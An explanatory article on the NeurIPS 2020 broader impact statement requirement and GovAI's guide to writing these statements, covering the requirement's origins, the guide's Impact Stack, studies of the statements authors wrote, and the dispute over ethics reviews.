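# GovAI's 2020 guide to writing NeurIPS broader impact statements

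## The 2020 requirement and where it came from

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a broader impact statement, a section on the good and bad effects their research might have on society. Few computer scientists had any training in writing one. Seven researchers at or linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded with an unofficial guide.

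Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas many other sciences rely on journals. They submit full papers, and other researchers review them without knowing who the authors are. Area chairs oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, and program chairs run the whole process. A news report on the 2020 meeting, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, called NeurIPS the field's most prestigious conference. Acceptance at such a venue often significantly affects a researcher's career, which is why the organisers of a sister conference tested their own reviewing in *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*. NeurIPS could therefore attach a condition to submission and expect thousands of people to meet it, whereas researchers could ignore a voluntary code of ethics.

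### The proposal of 2018

The idea of using peer review in this way was two years old. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) first posted *It's Time to Do Something* online in March 2018, writing as members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society. They complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work in papers, grant proposals and press releases but leave out the harms. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote up what a treatment cures and ignored its side effects. They wrote that researchers can no longer "simply assume that our research will have a net positive impact", a line NeurIPS later quoted in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*.

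Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers require papers and proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Papers and proposals usually covered the benefits already, so in practice reviewers would be insisting on the harms. Authors would have to support each claimed impact, probably by citing earlier research or reputable press coverage, and could do so in a section near the end of the paper, next to the usual limitations section. To judge which impacts were "reasonable", Hecht and colleagues suggested starting with a lenient test, under which authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

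One of their examples is a grant proposal for robots that care for older people at home. The applicants would normally cite lower costs and the "repetitive" tasks that workers would be spared. More than a million people worked in home healthcare in the United States at the time. Under the new rule, reviewers would reject a proposal that left out what might happen to those workers' jobs.

Hecht and colleagues treated harmful research as a separate problem from misdescribed research. They thought public funders should be very critical of proposals likely to do more harm than good, since taxpayers have no reason to fund research that harms them, but that conferences should still publish such research. They also thought researchers who repeatedly chose antisocial projects should find it harder to get jobs, tenure or promotion, as plagiarists do.

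They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone admits it. They also argued that many harms are visible well in advance, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs. The first reply is a good one against any author who advertises benefits, but the second relies on technologies with an obvious use. A faster way of fitting statistical models of every kind gives much less basis for prediction. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) wrote that the uses of foundational research are notoriously difficult to foresee. They added that predicting how those uses will affect society is harder still, even for social scientists and ethicists who specialise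 in it. Ashurst was also the first-named author of the GovAI guide.

Hecht and colleagues also foresaw that some authors would paste in boilerplate. They discouraged it, but thought even boilerplate would be an improvement because the existing literature almost never mentioned harm.

### What NeurIPS asked for

In February 2020, the program chairs used NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) to require that authors include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They told authors to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The only reason they gave there was that this would provide "a balanced perspective".

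The phrase "ethical aspects" can include the conduct of the research, such as how a team collected its data. "Future societal consequences" extends to what happens when other people build something with the method. The original researchers may have no part in these downstream consequences and no control over them.

In a separate announcement, which Prunkl and colleagues quote, the organisers asked researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, suggested a more immediate cause in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020). She said conferences had published ethically questionable work in the previous year, including an algorithm for generating comments that could spread misinformation on social media.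 Prunkl and colleagues still found the purpose unclear. The organisers might have wanted to raise awareness, anticipate harms or catch unethical projects, and nobody could tell whether the statements were working without knowing which of these was the goal.

The practical rules were light. Like the references, the statement did not count towards the eight-page limit on content, so authors gave up no room for results. NeurIPS (2020) confirmed in its frequently asked questions (FAQ) for authors that everyone had to include the section, but allowed some to write that a discussion was "not applicable". They could do this if their work was "very theoretical" or so general that they foresaw no particular application. For theoretical papers without foreseeable effects, the organisers supplied a sentence: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Other authors got a template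 with slots for benefits, harms and what might happen if the system failed. For further help, the organisers linked to Hecht and colleagues, the GovAI guide and one paper with a sample discussion.

The second ground for opting out is strange. A general method may have more downstream consequences than a narrow one, because more people can use it for more things. The exemption excused some papers because their consequences were hard to predict, even if the stakes were high.

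The organisers gave conflicting accounts of whether reviewers would see the statements. Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that they would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, so that reviewers wouldn't learn the authors' identities. In the FAQ, however, the organisers told authors to include the section in the version they submitted for review. Littman's reason better fits another new rule, the disclosure of funding and competing interests, which the call required only for accepted papers.

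### Whether a statement could sink a paper

NeurIPS said in its FAQ that it could not reject a submission solely on the basis of its broader impact section. But in the call, the program chairs had warned that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations", regardless of its scientific quality. They named methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury.

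A paper could have an adequate impact statement and still raise ethical concerns about the research itself. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had a separate question for each. Question 11 asked whether the submission adequately addressed the broader impact of the work, and reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. Question 12 asked whether the submission raised potential ethical concerns. A yes to question 12 was not supposed to affect the reviewer's score. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper went to an ethics review by dedicated reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. Littman told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from these reviewers as well as from the technical ones.

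If a paper proves a harmless result about sorting but has a careless impact statement, it should get a poor answer to question 11 and no other penalty. A paper about a system built to injure people may still be rejected, even if its statement is thoughtful and passes question 11. The chairs rejected no paper for lacking a statement, but they rejected four after ethics review.

The separation was less clean for authors. In the blog post *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, Hullman (2020), a computer scientist who did not publish at NeurIPS, tried to make sense of the official messages. She noticed that a reviewer might see no ethical problem in a paper until a frank impact statement pointed one out. The reviewer could then flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers could reject it. The research would formally be the ground for rejection, but the statement would have prompted it. An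 author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to spot would therefore be slightly safer not mentioning it.

Her point is about incentives, and she did not show that anyone had held back for this reason. But nothing in the NeurIPS rules removed the incentive. No reviewer score depended on candour, and the organisers promised no protection to authors who volunteered a problem. In 2018, Hecht and colleagues had proposed that reviewers reject papers that misrepresented their impacts, which would have made it risky to leave out a known harm. NeurIPS did not adopt that part of the proposal, so the most a thin statement could lead to was a "no" on question 11.

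### How it differed from older checks

Other institutions had been asking researchers about ethics or impact for years. Prunkl and colleagues compared NeurIPS with three of them: institutional review boards, which must usually approve research on human subjects before it begins; public research funders; and a few ACM conferences, mostly on computer networks, with their own ethics rules. The table is based on their comparison.

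| | Which research? | Direct effects only? | Must authors name harms? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All, except very theoretical work | No, downstream consequences count | Yes | Late, at submission |
| Review boards | Research on human subjects | Yes | Yes | Early, before the study |
| Funders | All | No | Seldom, the stress is on benefits | Early, at application |
| ACM conferences | Varies, often research with users or their data | Yes | Yes | Late, at submission |

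Review boards had been rare in computer science, and much machine learning research involves no human subjects as the boards define them. Where a board does have authority, it focuses on the people in the study. Under United States federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore approve a face recognition experiment because the volunteers had consented, without asking who might later use the software.

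The networking conferences stay close to this model. SIGCOMM, SIGMETRICS and others require review board approval for studies of users, and reserve the right to make their own assessment. In 2015 SIGCOMM's program committee had a long debate about a paper on internet censorship. The study had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were reachable. The committee published the paper with a statement at the top flagging the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take this as evidence that oversight by peers weakens when a community has not yet agreed on its norms. NeurIPS was in that position in 2020, on a much vaguer subject than consent. Littman acknowledged that norms for the statements were "not yet well established" and would take several conferences to form.

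Some computing conferences have since widened their rules. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, required an ethics section in every submission for 2025 and asked authors to consider harms that could arise during the research, on publication and in the future, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024).

Funders' requirements come closest in scope to the NeurIPS one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts", and the conference's term echoes the second. But *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) notes that the NSF uses the term to mean benefits to society. Applicants competing for money also have little reason to mention anything else.

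Researchers may overlook wider harms even when asked about them directly. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment by Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg, in which nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list any environmental, health, societal or other impacts that might result from their innovation. Very few addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said that they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This was one trial in a different science, but the request was close to the one NeurIPS made, and these applicants were writing before their projects began, when they could still change their plans.

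By the time NeurIPS authors submitted a paper, they had chosen the problem, collected the data and run the experiments. A review board can stop a study before anyone is exposed to it, and a funder can ask for a different design or decline to pay, but conference organisers first see the research when it is finished. They can ask for changes to the text, have a dataset removed or refuse to publish. Even refusing to publish would not keep the method from many readers, because NeurIPS let authors post their papers online before and during review.

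If the requirement changed research, it would therefore mostly do so by changing researchers' next projects. Hecht and colleagues had counted on this, reasoning that researchers who knew they would later have to write about harms might build something different. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that in time a generation of researchers would choose their topics with impacts in mind. They also warned that a separate section written at the end could teach authors to treat ethics as a formality to complete once the work is done. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, had recently dropped its separate impact section, "Pathways to Impact", because it wanted applicants to deal with impact inside the project plan.

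## What the guide offered and the reasoning behind it

GovAI published its unofficial guide in May 2020, about three months after the call for papers. According to Carina Prunkl, the requirement took the authors by surprise, and they wrote two pieces in response. The guide was for researchers who had to write a statement. The companion article, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, was about whether such a requirement could work and how conferences should run it.

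The guide had seven authors, according to GovAI's 2020 annual report. Carolyn Ashurst and Prunkl worked at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Jan Leike at OpenAI, and Yarin Gal in Oxford's computer science department. The others were Markus Anderljung, Toby Shevlane and GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe. Leike and Gal did machine learning research, so they might have to write such statements themselves.

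In *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (2020), Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues hoped that assessing impacts would, over time, build the field's expertise in technology governance and "help build bridges to other researchers and policymakers". Such practice could be useful even if many predictions turned out wrong, just as students learn from exercises they fail. But students usually have a teacher to mark their work, while NeurIPS authors got only a brief verdict from reviewers who mostly had the same training as they did.

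GovAI counted over 14,000 views of the guide by the end of 2020, compared with roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. Page views include repeat visits and people who were only curious, so the figure is a poor measure of how many authors used the advice.

### From a technical result to a social effect

The guide gave authors guiding questions, some example statements and the Impact Stack, a way of thinking through the layers of a technology's impact. This account of the guide is based on GovAI's summary and on papers that discuss it.

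Layers matter because a typical NeurIPS paper presents a method, and a method has little effect on people until someone builds something with it. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), concluded that authors could use guidance on connecting technical contributions to consequences for society. The following example is adapted from their discussion, not from the guide. Suppose a team makes image recognition more reliable on blurred, dark or partly hidden pictures. A self-driving car that used the method would make fewer errors about what is on the road, which would mean fewer injuries.

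Every step in that chain depends on an assumption. The team's tests have to resemble real roads, and a manufacturer has to adopt the method. Recognition errors have to cause a meaningful share of crashes, or removing them will not save many people. If owners trust the improved car enough to drive in heavy snow, when they would once have stayed at home, some of the gain disappears. The team can judge its own tests, but would need a road safety researcher to assess most of the rest. It would also have to consider the method's use in other products. Software that recognises partly hidden faces could help police find a missing child or help a government identify masked protesters.

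Anderljung and Dafoe, who helped write the guide, had tried this kind of reasoning on a much more general advance. In a 2020 paper with Aaron Tucker of Cornell University, they considered data efficiency, meaning how much a system can learn from a given amount of data. As GovAI describes it, they asked what would happen if researchers improved data efficiency, and looked at market concentration, malicious use, privacy and robustness. Few topics at NeurIPS are more general, so an author can probably find something to write even about very general work. But the three had a whole paper for this, and NeurIPS was asking for a short section from people who mainly worked on other things.

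Brent Hecht, who was listed first on the 2018 proposal, published shorter advice in *Suggestions for Writing NeurIPS 2020 Broader Impacts Statements*. He recommended starting the statement early. He also addressed reviewers, which NeurIPS had done only briefly. In a passage that Hullman quotes, he told them to judge the "rigor" with which authors disclosed a submission's impacts, not the impacts themselves, and to take a "big tent" approach while norms developed. These parts of his advice covered when to start the statement and how to review it, while the GovAI guide gave more help with reasoning about impacts.

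Starting early is sensible because an author who spots a problem in time can still change the project. Nanayakkara and colleagues also wanted conferences to encourage an early start. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman noted that technology research still had no established process for considering ethics in time to act on it, for example by choosing another direction. She thought that raising ethical questions in the related-work section might help authors who begin well before the deadline, because they often write that section first, but she doubted that it would make much difference in many cases.

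### What the requirement might achieve

Five of the guide's authors wrote the companion article with Helena Webb, also at Oxford, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2021. Gal and Shevlane gave feedback. Prunkl and colleagues supported the requirement only conditionally. They thought its success was "by no means guaranteed" and that conferences should keep such a rule only if the benefits outweighed the risks and costs.

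The guide grouped the possible benefits of impact statements under anticipation, action, reflection and coordination. These headings closely follow a framework for responsible innovation from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder.

Anticipation relies on researchers' knowledge of their own methods, which often lets them guess where people will apply a technique and how it is likely to fail. Regulation usually lags well behind new technology, a delay scholars call the pacing problem, and a warning at the research stage would give everyone more time. Action could then follow, with researchers looking for a fix or changing direction, legislators acting before the harm occurred, and the public putting pressure on companies.

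Prunkl and colleagues used "reflection" to mean that authors and readers would become more aware of the issues, including the interests of the people most at risk. Coordination would come from reading many statements together. If most researchers in an area named the same risk, policymakers would have better reason to act on it. Disagreement would show where the field needed more discussion, and specialists elsewhere could identify problems to study.

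Reflection is the easiest of these to get, since an author can benefit even if nobody reads the statement. Coordination is much harder, because the statements sat at the back of technical papers, where few policymakers were likely to look. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues later gathered all 1,898 statements from the published papers into a dataset, which made comparisons across the field practical. NeurIPS had announced no plan to collect or use the statements this way when it asked for them.

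### What might go wrong

Prunkl and colleagues based several of their warnings on experience with research funding. Some scientists applying to the US National Science Foundation had found its broader impacts criterion confusing, inappropriate or burdensome, and critics had complained that many answers lacked substance. NeurIPS authors could react in the same way, writing vague or one-sided statements and coming to resent the whole subject of responsible research. A statement that left out the main danger might also falsely reassure readers.

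The requirement also risked trivialising ethics. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that people might think it inappropriate to ask an ethicist for a statement on whether fairness can be implemented in a computationally feasible way. Asking a computer scientist for a few paragraphs on ethics could suggest that the subject needs no expertise and that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, although preventing harm takes many people.

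This is hard to reconcile with the hope that researchers will anticipate impacts because they are well placed to do so. Both ideas can hold only if the work is divided, as in the car example. Computer scientists can explain how a system tends to fail, and people who study roads, hospitals or policing can work out what those failures would do. NeurIPS asked paper authors to do both.

Prunkl and colleagues also feared that the requirement would polarise the research community along political or institutional lines, or between researchers with more and fewer resources. This is the most speculative item on their list, and they gave no example of it from another field.

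Some of the causes they identified involve ignorance, such as computer scientists' lack of training and the absence of good practice to copy. Other causes would affect even an author who knew what to write. Careful statements take time, and conference deadlines are tight. If the statement hardly affects acceptance, most authors will spend their remaining time on the experiments. A company may also have commercial or legal reasons to want its employees to play down a risk. Authors in that position can fill the section with minor risks that threaten nobody's interests, perhaps without noticing, because people tend to reason towards conclusions that suit them.

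A guide is a good remedy for the first kind of problem, because a list of questions may greatly help an author who has never worked out how a method would reach its users. Better questions will not persuade an author who has already seen the danger and would prefer not to disclose it in print.

### Proposals to the organisers

For this reason, Prunkl and colleagues recommended more than guidance. They also made proposals on transparency, incentives and public deliberation, and called all of them tentative.

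On transparency, they wanted organisers to explain the purpose of the statements and the length, format and scope they expected. They also wanted authors to know how reviewers assess a statement and how it affects acceptance, and reviewers to have benchmarks to apply. Benchmarks matter because reviewers judging forecasts about society would probably disagree even more than institutional review boards do. Studies show that different boards can reach very different decisions, even though they deal with the relatively well-defined question of how a study affects its participants.

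They recommended that conferences or their sub-communities go well beyond a blog post by developing their own tools and examples, training authors, and instructing reviewers. They also suggested a pool of AI ethics experts who had agreed to give authors feedback.

They suggested incentives ranging from reviewers' comments to making an unsatisfactory statement grounds for rejection. They favoured including the statements in peer review, though they recognised that the reviewing system was already under strain. Conferences could also give prizes for good statements and encourage authors to cite them. The citation proposal is attractive because it requires few resources and researchers already compete for citations.

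Prizes and citations would reward authors for writing well about risks they were willing to discuss. They would do less for authors with a reason to stay silent, such as those in Hullman's example, who could only lose by pointing out a problem that reviewers had missed. Prunkl and colleagues recommended investigating ways to reduce the legal and reputational harm that candour could bring, but they suggested no particular way, so the hardest incentive problem remained largely unsolved.

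To encourage deliberation, Prunkl and colleagues asked organisers to collect feedback, publish their evaluation of the requirement and debate its future openly. They also wanted organisers or independent researchers to gather data on the quality of the statements and on whether authors' institutions influenced them. They had some reason to think a research community can enforce norms through open criticism. After the journal *PNAS* published a study of "emotional contagion" on social networks, pressure from researchers led it to attach an editorial expression of concern. GovAI also helped organise a workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference, with speakers including Hecht, Deborah Raji and Iason Gabriel, the conference's ethics adviser.

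### How much guidance can do

Prunkl and colleagues' best evidence for the value of guidance was the British grant experiment that had left applicants feeling ill-equipped. EPSRC ran it within a call for research on using nanoscience to capture and use carbon dioxide. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, found that most of the impacts applicants identified concerned the health of the researchers, who would be making and handling nanoparticles. Applicants could identify and manage these risks with reasonable certainty.

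Prunkl and colleagues took this as a demonstration that researchers need guidance. The interviews support them, but the pilot did not compare applicants who had guidance with applicants who had none, and there are other explanations for the cautious answers. According to EPSRC's (2010) summary of a workshop on the results, peer reviewers assessed the lists of risks and the funding panel used them as a secondary criterion, so applicants had a reason to name risks they could show to be under control. Owen and Goldberg themselves connected the missing social impacts with the uncertainty and unpredictability of innovation, which guidance cannot remove.

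The applicants who went further used additional people and methods. Some planned life cycle assessments, which add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Others planned to look for new impacts as the research progressed, so they could change its course, and some wanted to involve the public. A second funder, the Economic and Social Research Council, had offered to pay for good social science within the projects, but NeurIPS authors had no such offer. The pilot therefore supports the proposal for a pool of experts at least as well as it supports a written guide.

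It also reports that participants in the EPSRC workshop generally thought the approach was worth pursuing, but agreed that funders should apply it to whole research programmes, not single projects. NeurIPS, however, was applying it to single papers.

Prunkl and colleagues warned that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate, while too little guidance could lead to poor statements, and they left it to the community to find the balance. NeurIPS had made both mistakes, since it explained little about the purpose of the statements but supplied sentences for authors to reuse. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues later found that some authors had closely followed the four bullet points in the conference's template.

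Guiding questions are harder to copy than a sentence with blanks because the author has to answer them for a particular method. Example statements are much easier to imitate, but they were what researchers most wanted when Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped them, in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Ashurst, Hine and colleagues wrote that outside guidance, including the GovAI guide and Hecht's suggestions, provided "some additional help for researchers". Ashurst was partly judging her own work, and the team did not compare authors who had used a guide with those who had not.

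## What researchers wrote in 2020 and what they thought of the task

Researchers began arguing about the requirement as soon as the call for papers came out in February 2020. VentureBeat reported that Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He thought social impact should be left to researchers who specialise in it, and suggested requiring the conference's corporate sponsors to publish statements about their own effects on society.

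Joe Redmon, who helped create YOLO, a system that detects objects in images in real time, replied that he had given up computer vision research because of the harm it might do. He thought almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took its wider effects seriously. Deborah Raji said that leaving the subject to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She thought many people were alarmed because their education, like hers, had given them no vocabulary for such questions. She expected researchers to reflect more if they had to take the time to write a statement.

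### How authors went about it

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, then of the Montreal company Element AI, asked researchers how they had found the task. They shared an anonymous online survey through Slack channels, email lists and social media, and analysed 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper that year. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether the respondents were representative of everyone who submitted. The responses are therefore better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion was.

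Most of the 37 authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Thirty-one wrote it only with their co-authors. Almost half said the task was not challenging. More than three quarters believed that the statements had played no part in the assessment of their papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate. Even so, 16 were confident or very confident that theirs was adequate. Some may have written good statements, but others may have concluded that anything would pass. Most of those who spent less than an hour had their papers accepted, as one would expect under a rule that no paper could be rejected because of its statement.

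Some respondents who worked on theory thought their results were so far from any application that they could only speculate. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others saw the requirement as a bureaucratic constraint or another burden on overworked people. Several did not feel qualified to judge their work's impact on society. Supporters valued thinking about impact more than the written statement, and one said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

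The complaint about speculation has some scholarly support. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) cited Collingridge's 1982 principle that nobody can predict the social consequences of a technology early in its life. But they conjectured that researchers often miss harms because they fail to imagine them, and asked what might reduce such failures. Both explanations probably apply to some papers, but guidance can remedy only a lack of imagination.

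Abuhamad and Rheault also asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. Of the 50 respondents, 28 (56%) said no and 22 (44%) said yes. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the result is too close to show which way NeurIPS authors leaned. Those who rejected the framing did not necessarily object to considering impact at all. Respondents generally seemed to think the subject important, but were unsure who should assess it and how. Theorists divided evenly, although they had the best grounds for calling the exercise speculative. Postdoctoral and mid-career researchers liked the framing more than students and senior researchers did.

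Respondents agreed much more about what would help. Ninety-two percent said examples of statements would have been most useful, and guidelines were the second most popular request. Respondents wanted to know when a statement applied to their work as well as how to write one. GovAI had therefore identified a need, at least among these respondents. But one expected the statements to become "pro forma" once authors could look to previous years' papers for inspiration.

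### Short statements, and some missing ones

Carolyn Ashurst, a co-author of the GovAI guide, was one of four researchers who studied the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. Authors may have kept their statements short because they lacked time or interest, but they may also have thought that NeurIPS wanted short statements. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that the example the organisers recommended was only 191 words long.

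The program chairs published figures for submissions, including papers they later rejected. Hullman quotes their report that about 9% had no broader impact section and that most had one of about 100 words. There were more than 9,000 submissions, so over 800 lacked the compulsory section. The chairs allowed this during review but required accepted papers to include the section in their final versions.

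Researchers with accepted papers could still opt out by stating that a discussion did not apply to their work. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". Ashurst and colleagues treated every statement over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the remaining 361 by hand. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of the total. Some statements were hard to classify, such as one that anticipated no impacts that were not "well understood by now" and another that said the method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. Ashurst and colleagues marked 74 statements as ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Depending on how one treats the ambiguous cases, the true share could be from about 7% to 11%.

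The subject of a paper made a large difference. These are the two areas with the most opt-outs and the two with the fewest, from the data of Ashurst and colleagues:

| Primary subject area | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theory papers had some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could decline to write one. This is fairly good evidence that people were willing to try, but weaker evidence that they reflected, since an author can write 117 words without much thought.

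Among applied papers, impact statements averaged 265 words in health and only 166 in computer vision. Vision researchers might have been expected to have more to discuss, since Redmon had left the field over its dangers. But a statement's length doesn't show whether it identifies serious risks.

### Benefits, harms and the trouble with counting words

To check whether authors gave benefits and harms equal attention, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" in the statements, leaving out negated uses. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms for "strength" were also about twice as common as synonyms for "limitation".

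The researchers called these counts a "crude proxy". An author who writes that hospitals could use a method probably means this as a benefit, but the sentence contains no synonym for "positive". Similarly, a warning that a government could use the software to track protesters might add nothing to the negative count. The official template also supplied the phrases "potential positive impact" and "negative consequences", so anyone who filled in the blanks would add to both counts, even if the rest of the statement was empty. Given these problems, a difference of one word per statement is weak evidence.

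Better evidence comes from people who read the statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos did a thematic analysis of a sample of 300, reading them closely and grouping the ideas that recurred. They looked at how authors expressed consequences, including how specific and certain they were, which areas of life they mentioned, and what they recommended for reducing harm. They found that some authors left out negative impacts, some said there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly. These findings agree with the word counts and don't depend on anyone's choice of vocabulary.

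The most common theme was bias, which appeared in 24% of the sample, followed by robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment and interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a system's workings, each appeared in 10%. Labour appeared in only 6%, which is surprisingly low given that jobs were one of the main examples Hecht and colleagues used in 2018 to argue for such a requirement. The call for papers had named bias as a harm, so some authors may have been repeating a concern they knew the organisers had.

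Many of these themes are also technical research topics. A machine learning researcher can work on robustness or fairness without leaving the field, whereas unemployment is mostly a problem for people in other fields. Some authors described only their method's technical benefits for other researchers in their area and left out its effects on society. An author might write that a faster algorithm will let people train larger models, without considering what anyone would do with those models. The guide's Impact Stack might have helped these authors.

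Nobody can tell from these studies whether the guide influenced the statements, because none of the researchers separated its effect from that of everything else authors had read. Comparing authors who read the guide with those who didn't would not settle the question either, because the authors who cared most were probably the most likely to look for advice. A well-organised statement isn't evidence of the guide's influence, since its author may have followed the template's four prompts instead.

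Other authors interpreted the task in ways the organisers probably had not intended. Ashurst and colleagues found that some considered only new impacts, and some only immediate ones, such as those within the next six months. Others wrote about whether people could reproduce their results. These misunderstandings are a good argument for clearer guidance, since the authors had made an effort but answered a different question.

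The statements are also a poor guide to what researchers around the world were worried about. Two thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and 13% had one at Google. Only three papers had an author at an African institution. If most statements named the same risks, policymakers would have learned only what a fairly narrow group was worried about. Papers written entirely in the United States had longer statements than those written entirely in China (182 words versus 135), but this may have more to do with writing in English than with attitudes to ethics.

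### The exception

The longest statement had 4,337 words, about 31 times the median. It appeared in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that presented the language model GPT-3 and won one of the conference's best paper awards. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. This analysis was some authors' main contribution to the paper, and a list at the end credited individuals for their work on fairness, threats and the impact section.

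Very few teams could have done the same. Most survey respondents had written their statements without outside help, while OpenAI had people on the project whose job was to study its effects. None of these studies examined whether companies that wrote long statements left out risks that were awkward for them.

GPT-3 is nevertheless a strong counterexample to the exemption for work so general that its authors foresaw no particular application. Few systems at the conference were more general than GPT-3, yet its authors wrote several pages on its possible consequences.

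### Whether the exercise trivialised ethics

Grosse's prediction seems to have been at least partly right. Prunkl and colleagues, who had listed trivialisation among the risks, noted that several referees had complained on social media about the statements' quality. Ashurst and colleagues accepted that readers might see the many very short statements as evidence of trivialisation. But they argued that nobody could judge the full potential of such a requirement from one year, particularly when authors had received little guidance or warning. Good practice takes time to develop, and in 2020 authors had hardly any earlier statements to learn from.

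This is a reasonable defence of the authors and would justify another attempt with better instructions, but it is a less convincing reason to expect improvement under the same rules. An author who believed that reviewers ignored the statement would have no more reason to work on it in the fifth year than in the first. Ashurst and colleagues recognised this, writing that "in many ways the process incentivised minimal engagement".

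Short and hurried statements show that many authors did not treat the task as important, but Grosse claimed that the policy would lead to trivialisation, and nobody measured researchers' attitudes before and after it. Without the requirement, many of the same people would presumably have written nothing about harm. Jack Poulson, founder of the industry watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw value "even in getting people to think about these things", according to the news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. The confusing official messages also prompted Hullman, who was outside the conference, to read more about ethics in machine learning.

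She was more critical of the supporters' habit of calling the requirement a big experiment. She thought this was honest but would not help researchers trust the organisers' plans. It was also hard to tell whether they valued reflection for its own sake or wanted the statements so that other people could decide which technology to pursue.

### The ethics reviews

By the time of the conference in December, the ethics reviews had become more controversial than the statements. NeurIPS had appointed an ethics adviser and invited 22 ethics reviewers. They assessed only the 13 papers that a reviewer had flagged and that had strong technical reviews. The chairs rejected four of these and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven teams had to revise their broader impact sections thoroughly to explain more clearly the risks and how to reduce them. Others had to make changes such as removing a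 problematic dataset. The chairs did not separately report what happened to the remaining two papers.

Thirteen papers is about one in 700 submissions, though reviewers may have flagged many more that failed on technical grounds. The quality of the statement affected publication for authors who had to rewrite theirs, but almost everyone else could treat the section as a formality.

Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science at the University of Washington, was alarmed even by this small number. He asked on Twitter how the conference would guard against ideological bias and why it was policing the ethics of technical papers at all, GeekWire reported. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), he complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on "the social goods and evils of this obscure technical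 advance". This overstates the burden, because a sufficiently theoretical or general paper could meet the requirement with one sentence.

Domingos's question about bias deserved a better answer than it got. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the company Parity, replied that qualitative methods have rigour and that people can assess ethics consistently. That may be true, but it does not show that these reviewers had done so. The leaders of Domingos's old department objected to his tone and to his dismissal of concerns about marginalised groups. They agreed that research can still be valuable if it has the potential to cause harm, but said nobody should be excused from considering that potential. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said considering it was "absolutely essential", but he agreed with Domingos about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

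The argument soon spread to the conference's change of name and the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru from Google. Prunkl and colleagues had feared that the requirement might divide researchers along political lines, and this dispute did. But the requirement was only one of several causes, and a quarrel among prominent people on Twitter is weak evidence of a split in the whole field.

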